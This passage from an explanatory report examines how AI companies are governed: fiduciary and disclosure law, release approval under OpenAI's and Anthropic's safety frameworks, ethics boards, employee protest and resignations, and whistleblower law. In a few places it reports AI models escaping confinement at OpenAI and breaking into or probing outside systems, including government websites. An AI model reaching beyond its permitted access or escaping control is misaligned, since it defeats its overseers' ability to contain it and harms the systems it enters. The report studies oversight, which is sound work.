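Even so, plaintiffs rarely win. The judge in Caremark called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, because a plaintiff must show bad faith, not just poor supervision. A board that receives monthly reports on how its chatbot affects teenagers, discusses them carefully and changes nothing has probably done its duty. Courts have also applied the duty mainly to companies that broke the law, so it is weakest where no law yet covers the danger. If the shareholders win, the damages normally go to the company, not to the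 people its product hurt.

### Pressure from disclosure law

Public companies must not mislead investors about anything important, so investors can challenge false statements about AI whether or not the underlying conduct is legal. Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars, paid $30 million in 2024 to settle claims that it had exaggerated how widely customers used its technology.

Courts distinguish between checkable claims and general boasts. A judge let investors sue over a statement that Cruise, General Motors' driverless car business, had taken the human "out of the loop", because remote operators stepped in every four or five miles. Tesla's statements that safety was "paramount" were too vague to sue over. By the same logic, an AI company takes a legal risk if it falsely tells investors that it tests every model for cyberattack skills before release, but takes very little risk by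 saying that it cares deeply about safety.

Liability for false disclosures encourages companies to be accurate, but also to say less. Microsoft publishes a detailed yearly report on its AI safeguards, which investors could in principle use against it, while Meta publishes very little of this kind. Disclosure law would punish Microsoft for a false statement about a safeguard, but it wouldn't require Meta to have the safeguard.

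### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for more independence from Alphabet, Google's parent company. They argued that a single company shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that their ideas had included a legal structure used by nonprofits. Google ended the talks that year, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

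DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because they had already sold the company, which depended on Google for money and computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their unusual structures while their founders still controlled the companies, which is much easier than persuading an owner to give up control later.

### Does legal form predict conduct?

If these structures matter, companies that have them should behave differently from companies that don't. Lévesque (2026) tests this in *Public Good or Private Gain?* by comparing the structures of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. Because OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, the comparison also covers changes within one company. Lévesque wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

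Lévesque concludes that all three favour money over mission when the two conflict, and that structure alone doesn't make them keep their promises. She expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further, but thinks they will help outsiders by allowing shareholder activism and bringing stricter disclosure rules. The votes at Alphabet and Meta suggest that such activism will achieve little wherever founders keep control.

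The evidence supports the claim that governance structure alone isn't enough to hold a company to its commitments. It is less clear that commercial pressure always prevails, because outsiders tend to hear when a company abandons a promise but may never hear when managers quietly drop a product to keep one. There is also at least one apparent counterexample. In February 2026, Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at great commercial risk, while OpenAI did not visibly do so. An analysis on LexBlog points out that OpenAI had the more elaborate structure and attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leader.

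That explanation is plausible, but one dispute isn't enough evidence to separate the effect of leadership from that of structure. Dario Amodei may have been willing to take the risk partly because investors couldn't easily remove him. People who worry about AI are also more likely to set up unusual structures, so a careful company with a trust might have been just as careful without one.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, includes company structure among its indicators. It describes the legal forms of eight companies, calling those of Anthropic and OpenAI uncommon and most of the others "for-profit", but doesn't score them. This is sensible, because eight companies are too few to show what effect structure has. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in a ranking of all eight, which would happen by chance only once in 28 times, structure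 might not be the reason. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies began with an unusual concern about AI's dangers, so their shared history or that concern could also explain the ranking.

Records of particular disputes would be more useful than a larger ranking. If Anthropic's trustees replaced a director who wanted to release a risky model, and the new board stopped the release, that would be strong evidence that the trust had made a difference. Alphabet has no equivalent body, so its outside shareholders could only file a proposal, which the founders have enough votes to defeat.

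## Safety committees, ethics boards and internal audit

Trustees, directors and shareholders rarely deal with a particular model until others in the company have made most of the decisions about it. By then engineers have trained the model, a safety team has tested it, and someone has set a launch date. Outsiders have wanted to see these internal procedures for years. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored AI developers on openness, including whether they disclosed how they decide to release a model.

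Suppose a company has built a model that could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The company's engineers have trained the model to refuse such requests, and its salespeople have told customers to expect the model in three weeks.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk using a model called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could use it.

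The first line is the people who make the product, who have to manage its risks. In the virus example, the lead researcher would estimate how much the model could help an amateur and how well the refusals work. The second line is specialists, such as a risk team, who help the builders but also challenge them. They might notice that the builders had tested the refusals only in English. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether everyone else is doing their job. They might discover that the risk team had found the same gap in the last four models and nobody had closed it.

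Internal auditors report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they check. They can therefore tell the directors when the company has a written procedure but does not follow it, even if the managers may prefer not to disclose this.

In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2022, however, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted it. The big companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected the risks that AI posed to society.

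Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and its popularity isn't evidence that it does. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers whose units had been audited perceived a larger fall in risk than managers whose units had not. But an audit could make managers feel safer without reducing risk. Critics of the model also argue that risk specialists are too close to the people pursuing profits, and that with several layers of checking, everyone can assume that someone else is responsible.

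Another weakness is that warnings may not pass from one line of defence to the next. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) discusses the models that escaped their confinement at OpenAI. The engineers closest to the models saw some of the unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood how serious it was until an audit about two months later, in July.

Management can also reorganise the second line at any time. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An internal auditor who reported to the board could tell the directors which account was right, and whether any work required by the company's safety policy had stopped.

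### Who approves a release

OpenAI would write two reports on the virus model, one on what it can do and one on how well refusals and other safeguards limit the danger. A Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and can recommend a release, more tests or stronger safeguards, but it can't stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

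Company leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. The framework explicitly says the group cannot "filibuster". The board and the Foundation's safety committee, which sit above management, can still block a release. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it complies with Californian and European law. It refers readers to the earlier framework for the rules on who approves a deployment.

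Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, must agree on whether the report is adequate and whether any release that depends on it can go ahead. They then send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which ordinarily don't have to approve it.

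Both Anthropic's board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report if one argument plays a major role in the company's decision to go ahead with a risky model, namely that the model adds little to the danger because rivals' models are just as risky. This is the only case in which the trustees have that power.

In the virus example, the two executives would need nobody else's approval if they argued that the refusals work. If they argued instead that a competitor's model already gives the same advice, the trustees could say no. Executives who expected the trustees to object would therefore have a reason to rely on the first argument, even if the second was closer to what they believed. The board can also rewrite the policy after consulting the trust, but the trust elects most of the board, which limits this loophole.

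Anthropic has some of the checks that an internal auditor would provide. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures. The firm could confirm, for example, that the chief executive received the virus report, but would not judge whether approving the model was wise. At least 200 employees see each final report without redactions, and staff can report violations anonymously.

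Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer, according to Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). This power is useful but slow, because reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment. If the virus model launched three weeks after the executives approved it, customers would probably have been using it for two weeks by the time the review came out.

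The safety frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft published in 2025 also kept release decisions inside the company. Microsoft assigned these decisions to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme or their delegates, and Meta to a leadership team. Google DeepMind sent models that reached its warning thresholds to internal review councils. Each company had people whose job was to raise objections, but none of the frameworks gave outsiders a vote on a release.

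Companies can stop expensive work when their leaders want to, and OpenAI's response to Astra shows how quickly. OpenAI announced its first concerns about the model's hacking abilities in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August 2026, the day after reaching that conclusion. By 18 August it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was also preparing a new version of its framework. A harder test would be a case in which the advisory group wanted to stop and the chief executive did not.

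These procedures cover only extreme dangers, so most stakeholders would get little from them even if they worked perfectly. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model's ability to write undetectable homework would not cross any of the framework's thresholds, so the Safety Advisory Group would have no reason to ask teachers what they thought of it.

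### Designing an ethics board

An ethics board can have a much broader job. The term covers any group a company sets up to promote ethical conduct, whether its members are employees or outsiders. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the decisions a company has to make when it creates one.

A company that sets up an ethics board has to decide what the board is for. The board could review each release, advise the directors, interpret the company's ethical principles or protect whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues think release decisions are among the best points at which to intervene, but they warn that the risk team may check less carefully if it expects the ethics board to catch mistakes. That would make things worse if the ethics board had time for only a quick look.

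The company also has to choose between an internal board and an external one. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and what is going on. Microsoft's internal committee on AI ethics, Aether, had about 20 members and regularly invited engineers to its working groups. But management can dissolve an internal board, and its members may worry about their careers if they oppose a popular product. Outsiders are freer to object, but they depend on the company for information. Without lying, the company can keep them quiet by burying an important test result in a long report and sending it the day before they meet.

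Choosing an ethics board's first members is the riskiest step, because a bad choice can destroy the board before it does anything. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a special committee choose them and letting the board choose its own members after that. They would let the company remove members for misconduct but not for their decisions. They also want boards to represent groups that technology companies have tended to ignore. As with Anthropic's trustees, though, those groups would not choose their representatives.

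Money and time limit what a board can do. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 for a year with two official meetings. That is reasonable pay for occasional advice, but nobody could examine a frontier model properly in two meetings. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, had a budget of $20 million a year. Meta paid the money into a trust several years in advance, which made it harder to punish the board for an unwelcome decision by cutting its funding.

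Finally, the company has to decide whether the board's decisions bind it. An internal board can rarely have that power, but a company can sign a contract that commits it to obey an external board. Even then, the board can't physically prevent a release. Suppose the contract sets a penalty of $20 million for ignoring a ruling, and delaying a model would cost the company $200 million. The company could ignore the ruling, pay the penalty and still come out $180 million ahead. To deter this, the penalty has to be larger than the gain from breaking the contract, and few companies would agree to that.

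These choices also depend on each other. A veto is useless if the board learns about a model after its launch, or if only the company can call the board's meetings. Schuett and colleagues note that requiring many members to be present for a vote (a high quorum) can bias a board towards doing nothing. That bias may be harmless for a board that only gives advice on principles, but not for one that has three weeks to object to the virus model.

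### Three boards under pressure

| Board | What tested it | Its power | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's external advisory council (2019) | Employees objected to two of its members | Advice | Google closed it a week after announcing it |
| Axon's ethics board (2022) | Axon announced Taser drones for schools without consulting it | Advice | Nine of its eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project |
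| Meta's Oversight Board | A steady flow of disputes over posts and accounts | Binding rulings on individual cases, advice on policy | Meta has to follow the rulings but can reject the advice |

Google announced its advisory council on AI ethics in March 2019. The eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Many Google employees objected to her views on transgender rights. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council, and Google then shut it down.

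The council's failure shows how hard it is to choose people to speak for the public. If all its members were acceptable to Google's staff, it would leave out views that millions of Americans hold, but including those views may offend both the staff and the groups whose rights are in question. A formation committee might have chosen better people, but it would have faced the same problem. Because the council never reviewed a product, its failure is not evidence about the quality of outside advice.

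Axon's ethics board lasted longer, and in 2019 the company took its advice not to put face recognition on police body cameras. Three years later, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing drones armed with Tasers to stop school shootings. A majority of the board had recently voted against even a limited trial of such drones with the police, and the company had not consulted the board about using them in schools. Nine board members resigned after the announcement.

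The resignations led Axon to put the project on hold, which the board's vote had not done. But members can resign only once, and those willing to do so were gone when Axon replaced the board with a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products. Advisory boards seem to have the most influence when a company cares about its reputation and members have credible reasons to leave, which makes them a fragile way to control dangerous products.

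Meta's Oversight Board is the only one of the three with binding power, and in 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that had any. If the Oversight Board orders Meta to restore a post, Meta has to do it. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but told the company that it could not leave the length open. Meta then set the suspension at two years.

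The board's decisions on single posts bind Meta, but Meta can still change the rules for billions of posts. The board's recommendations on general policy aren't binding, although Meta adopts many of them. By the board's own count in 2025, Meta had implemented or reported progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That is a good record for non-binding advice, but "progress" can cover a lot, and the count gives a clearer error message the same weight as a change in the rules on hate speech. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened several of its content rules. The board later criticised the company for announcing these changes hastily.

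An AI company could fairly easily copy this arrangement for individual complaints. A board could decide, for instance, whether a chatbot was right to refuse a nurse's question about drug overdoses, and the company would lose almost nothing by obeying. A board that ruled on model releases would be far more expensive to obey, because one decision could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta's willingness to accept rulings about posts is therefore weak evidence that any company would accept rulings about releases.

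### Publishing who can say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a much smaller first step, which is to make companies explain who has the power to stop them. They want every AI company to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

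To prevent vague assurances, they would accept only answers that include a named person, a date, a number others could check, and a stop the company has used or tested. A company that had never stopped anything could say so. Each company would also publish a map of who holds each power, who can override them, and who would be told about the override.

OpenAI could already supply much of this. Its framework says who decides, but the chief executive can designate someone else, so outsiders may not know who approved a given model. The company has paused a major training run, and the chair of the Foundation's safety committee has testified to two formal requests for a delay. But that testimony came out of a lawsuit, and there is no comparable information on how often the Safety Advisory Group objected or what happened when it did.

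Anthropic's policy is dated, identifies two decision-makers by position, and describes the roles of the board and the trust in detail. It does not require the company to publish how often anyone challenged, changed or stopped a release. Both companies could publish these figures without revealing anything useful to competitors or terrorists.

The number of releases a company stops would be a bad measure of safety on its own. Suppose one company considers 20 releases in a year, stops none, and changes eight after someone objects. Another stops four of its 20 and changes none of the others. The second company may have braver reviewers, or it may have careless engineers who bring unsafe models to the final meeting. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this problem and think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. Companies could inflate that figure by counting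 trivial edits, so outsiders would also need to see at least a few examples of the changes.

To answer the question about speed, Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to check it. If a company released a new generation every two months and its only review team needed three months for each, it would release six in a year but finish checking only four. They call this backlog "review debt". A growing gap between the two times would be a good reason to ask what the company was skipping, though the times don't measure safety, since a long review can be a poor one.

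The case for the proposal rests partly on a list of fifty older safeguards, from football referees to the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota assembly line. The authors argue that nearly all of them started as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for everyone else. The list is a good source of ideas but weak evidence that this rule would grow in the same way, because the authors chose the examples and people mostly remember the safeguards that lasted. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the proposal.

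A more serious objection is that publication doesn't give anyone new power. A company could name its chief executive as the only person who can stop a release, report that no release has ever been stopped, and change nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept this objection, and propose as a next step a contract that would put supervisors inside each company with the power to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability. The companies would pay into a shared fund, so that none of them directly paid its own supervisors.

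This resembles bank supervision, which also shows how such a system can fail. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor at an AI company would face similar pressure, with less legal authority. If an order to stop threatened years of work, the company could withdraw from the contract or move the work to a country where the contract didn't apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a contract can bind willing companies, but that the others will need a law.

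## How employees influence AI companies

Employees have influence over AI companies because they can stop working without anyone's permission, and some of them are very hard to replace. A supervisor or an ethics board, by contrast, has only the powers that a company or a law gives it.

### Why technical staff have leverage

Few people have trained a frontier model, and each company keeps its methods secret, so even an excellent recruit needs time to learn them. Suppose a company pays $10 million a day for computing, and the 30 engineers who understand its next training run resign together. If replacing them takes three months, the company spends about $900 million on computing it can't use properly. A school that cancels its subscription can't threaten a loss anywhere near that large. Most other workers in the industry, such as the contractors who label training data, can't either, because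 the company can replace them quickly.

Engineers can use this leverage for or against caution. Many own shares, and an engineer with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if a safety delay cuts the company's value by a tenth. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used their leverage to bring back the chief executive whom the board had fired. Shares give a company the most control over its staff while it can still take them away, but engineers who have sold enough of them can afford to quit on principle. A stock market listing like Anthropic's makes selling much easier.

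### Objecting inside the company

The easiest way for employees to object is to tell a manager, who may be able to fix the problem before anyone gets hurt but can also ignore it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. Outsiders are more likely to hear about warnings that managers dismiss than about those they act on, because people rarely leak a complaint once it has been resolved.

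Employees who object may also fear for their jobs. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its escaped models, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

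In a letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. In November, OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would do this work. The letter may have had no effect, because OpenAI had made the promise before the dispute became public.

OpenAI has not said exactly what the three employees did wrong, so it is hard to judge who is right. Even if the firings were justified, they could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators, because people who do not know which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

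### Project Maven and collective letters

When thousands of employees sign a letter, managers find the letter harder to ignore and the signers harder to punish. The best-known case at an AI company is Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Many Google employees learned only in early 2018 that their company was supplying the technology. About 4,000 eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google cancel the project and adopt an enforceable policy of never building "warfare technology". About a dozen employees resigned.

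In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work. The employees therefore got most of their first demand and part of their second.

The signatories were only about 5% of the staff at Google's parent company, compared with roughly nine in ten at OpenAI in 2023, so most of the workforce would have remained even if they had all quit. They won partly because giving in cost Google little. Its head of cloud computing reportedly told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, while the company's yearly revenue was more than $100 billion, although executives had hoped for much larger contracts later.

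The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Employees who win a policy can lack the numbers or energy to defend it seven years later.

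A more recent letter asked less of the companies. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Addressing the government makes sense if no company can realistically slow down alone. But company leaders can easily sign a letter that doesn't ask them to give anything up, so their signatures don't show that employees had any power over them.

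### Exit agreements and the right to warn

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May. It dropped the terms from its exit paperwork and released most former employees from their promises, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Kokotajlo had no vote and little legal protection, but publicity worked because the practice was very hard to defend once people knew about it.

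In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Don't make or enforce agreements that stop people criticising the company over risks.
- Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
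- Support a culture of open criticism.
- Don't retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and later that year it published its policy on raising concerns. It had conceded much of the letter's first principle a few weeks before the letter appeared, but it did not accept the fourth. The fourth principle is difficult for any company because it lets each employee decide when internal channels have failed and which secrets are safe to reveal. A careless employee could publish details that help someone build a weapon. But if the company alone decides what staff may say about its risks, it can hide the most embarrassing ones.

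Kokotajlo also thought that OpenAI was suppressing research. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish work on the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish. Changing the exit paperwork doesn't solve this problem, because people who want to stay have other reasons to keep quiet.

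### The resignations of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a statement reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026). He called on his colleagues to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), but Forlini (2026) complained that he never told the public what to do about the danger.

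Coxon's post received more than 150 million views within two days. A similar message from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, received 6.1 million when he left the company in May 2024. Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was timing, because the public had turned against data centres during 2026 and was more willing to hear bad news about AI. The number of views is therefore poor evidence that Coxon's argument was better than Leike's.

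People with inside knowledge of Anthropic also backed the researcher who quit. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team and did not resign, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

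Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access from inside the company. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

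Coxon may have influenced when Amodei published his essay, but he is a weaker explanation for what OpenAI did. Lau and colleagues report that AI companies disclosed a series of cases that same month in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems. OpenAI's models had reached US and Australian government websites. Such incidents give a company strong reasons to pause training even if no competitor's employee has resigned.

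OpenAI made no visible concession after David Robinson resigned. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's culture was the problem. His main demand was for nuclear-level safeguards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

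Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This is a good argument against relying on trial and error for severe dangers. A company would find it much harder to accept than a demand to cancel one contract, because it would have to change how it makes nearly everything.

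### Leaving or staying

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside these companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio rejects the excuse that a worse company or country would otherwise win the race, because he thinks none of them is ready to build such systems safely. He also quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who thought things might spiral out of control but had accepted the race and kept their heads down.

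Bengio has an interest in whether employees stay at AI companies, because he invites readers to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. He says openly that LawZero lacks people. He also concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that the public doesn't have.

OpenAI's record gives some support to staying rather than resigning. In May 2024, the company dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power, after both of the team's leaders left. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October when the team's leader resigned, as The Next Web reports. These departures didn't protect the teams, though the leaders may have left because they could see that their teams had no future, in which case staying would have achieved little. By August 2026, the heads of ethics and of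 safety systems had gone too, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

Resignations in protest also leave fewer objectors inside the company. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would sign a letter against releasing a risky model, but 200 of them resign. The next letter would get 100 signatures from the remaining 800 researchers, and managers could more easily dismiss it. Anthropic employees who join a competitor also give up their votes.

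Whether an employee should leave an AI company should depend on their job. When a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves, the company loses a scarce skill that it uses to make models more powerful, but little safety work. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may release its models just as soon, with less testing. Safety researchers who can point to decisions that changed because of their work have a good reason to stay. Those whose managers read their reports but don't act on them have much less reason, especially if the reports make a release look safer than it is.

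Employees who leave an AI company can continue to work on safety elsewhere. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, which evaluates AI models. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. An outside evaluator whose salary doesn't depend on a model's launch can say so more freely, but can examine only what the company agrees to share.

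In his letter, Bengio asks people to leave without setting the companies any conditions. Once they have resigned, the company has nothing left to gain by meeting their demands. Staff might get more by agreeing in advance to resign together if, say, a company releases a model that its own safety team has judged too dangerous. The 2023 revolt worked because hundreds of people made a credible threat and stated their demands.

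### What whistleblower law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" pointed out that this misses much of what worries AI staff, because many dangerous things a company might do with a model are still legal. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, and a federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley both try to close this gap.

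| | California's SB 53 | Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force | Introduced in May 2025, not passed as of August 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees working on AI more generally |
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic ones: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
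| Violations covered | Breaches of SB 53 itself | Breaches of federal law |

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can investigate or fix the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter. The quarterly reports could help directors who otherwise hear about problems only from managers.

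The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Employees need only show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This matters because companies almost always give another reason for the punishment. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies.

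SB 53 probably wouldn't have helped her, because a product that harms children one at a time doesn't meet the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Coxon would have faced a different obstacle, because pretraining researchers don't usually manage safety incidents. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's federal bill is designed to protect someone who takes a company's secrets directly to the press. SB 53 also wouldn't protect an engineer who warned that a homework tool would wreck schools' coursework, and the engineer would struggle to call that a danger to public safety under Grassley's bill.

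In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical whistleblower protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covers contractors, who do much of the industry's testing and data work. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has whistleblower provisions too. Sayidali and colleagues favour these proposals but find significant gaps in them.

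Some older laws also help. Now that Anthropic is listed, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects its employees if they report that the company has deceived investors, which could include lying about safety tests. All of these laws protect the person who gives the warning, but someone else still has to act on it.

### Employees on the board

A board seat would give employees a formal vote before anyone has to resign or leak information. Three of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023 worked at the company, but its staff hadn't elected them. Employees don't elect directors at OpenAI or Anthropic today.

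The best evidence on worker directors comes from Germany. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) studies a rule that gave workers a third of the seats on the supervisory boards of stock corporations. In August 1994, Germany abolished the rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but most existing ones had to keep their worker directors indefinitely. The economists compared corporations founded shortly before and after the change. To check that those founded afterward didn't differ for some other reason, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect.

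Worker directors did not raise a company's wages relative to other employers' or win workers a larger share of its profits. The study found that companies with worker directors had more capital, both in total and per worker, and that a larger share of their income went to capital. Critics had expected owners to invest less, for fear that workers would use their board seats to claim the returns.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a few worker directors will scare off investment, at least in companies like these. It also gives little support to the idea that a minority of seats will raise pay. Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy reviewed the wider research in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found that codetermination had zero or small positive effects. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little real authority. When workers hold a third of the seats, the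 shareholders' directors can outvote them by voting together.

The study provides much less evidence about whether worker directors would make AI companies safer, because it measured pay and investment, not harm to outsiders. The companies were mostly small and ordinary, in a country with strong unions and a long tradition of consulting workers. Few of their employees had millions of dollars that depended on the share price. If OpenAI's staff had elected a third of its board in 2023, those directors would probably have voted to keep Altman.

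Worker directors might help a board more through the information they bring than through their votes. If OpenAI's staff had elected a director, the engineers who saw the first unauthorised traffic from its escaped models could have called that director without asking a manager first, and the board might have learned of it before the audit.

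## Asking the public how AI should behave

Most people affected by AI don't work for an AI company, so they can't threaten to resign or elect a colleague to its board. Since 2022, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have instead asked the public for its views, often on how a chatbot should behave, in exercises involving from a few hundred to tens of thousands of people. These are all consultations, because the company keeps the decision, but in some it is much easier to trace how people's answers affected a product.

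### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

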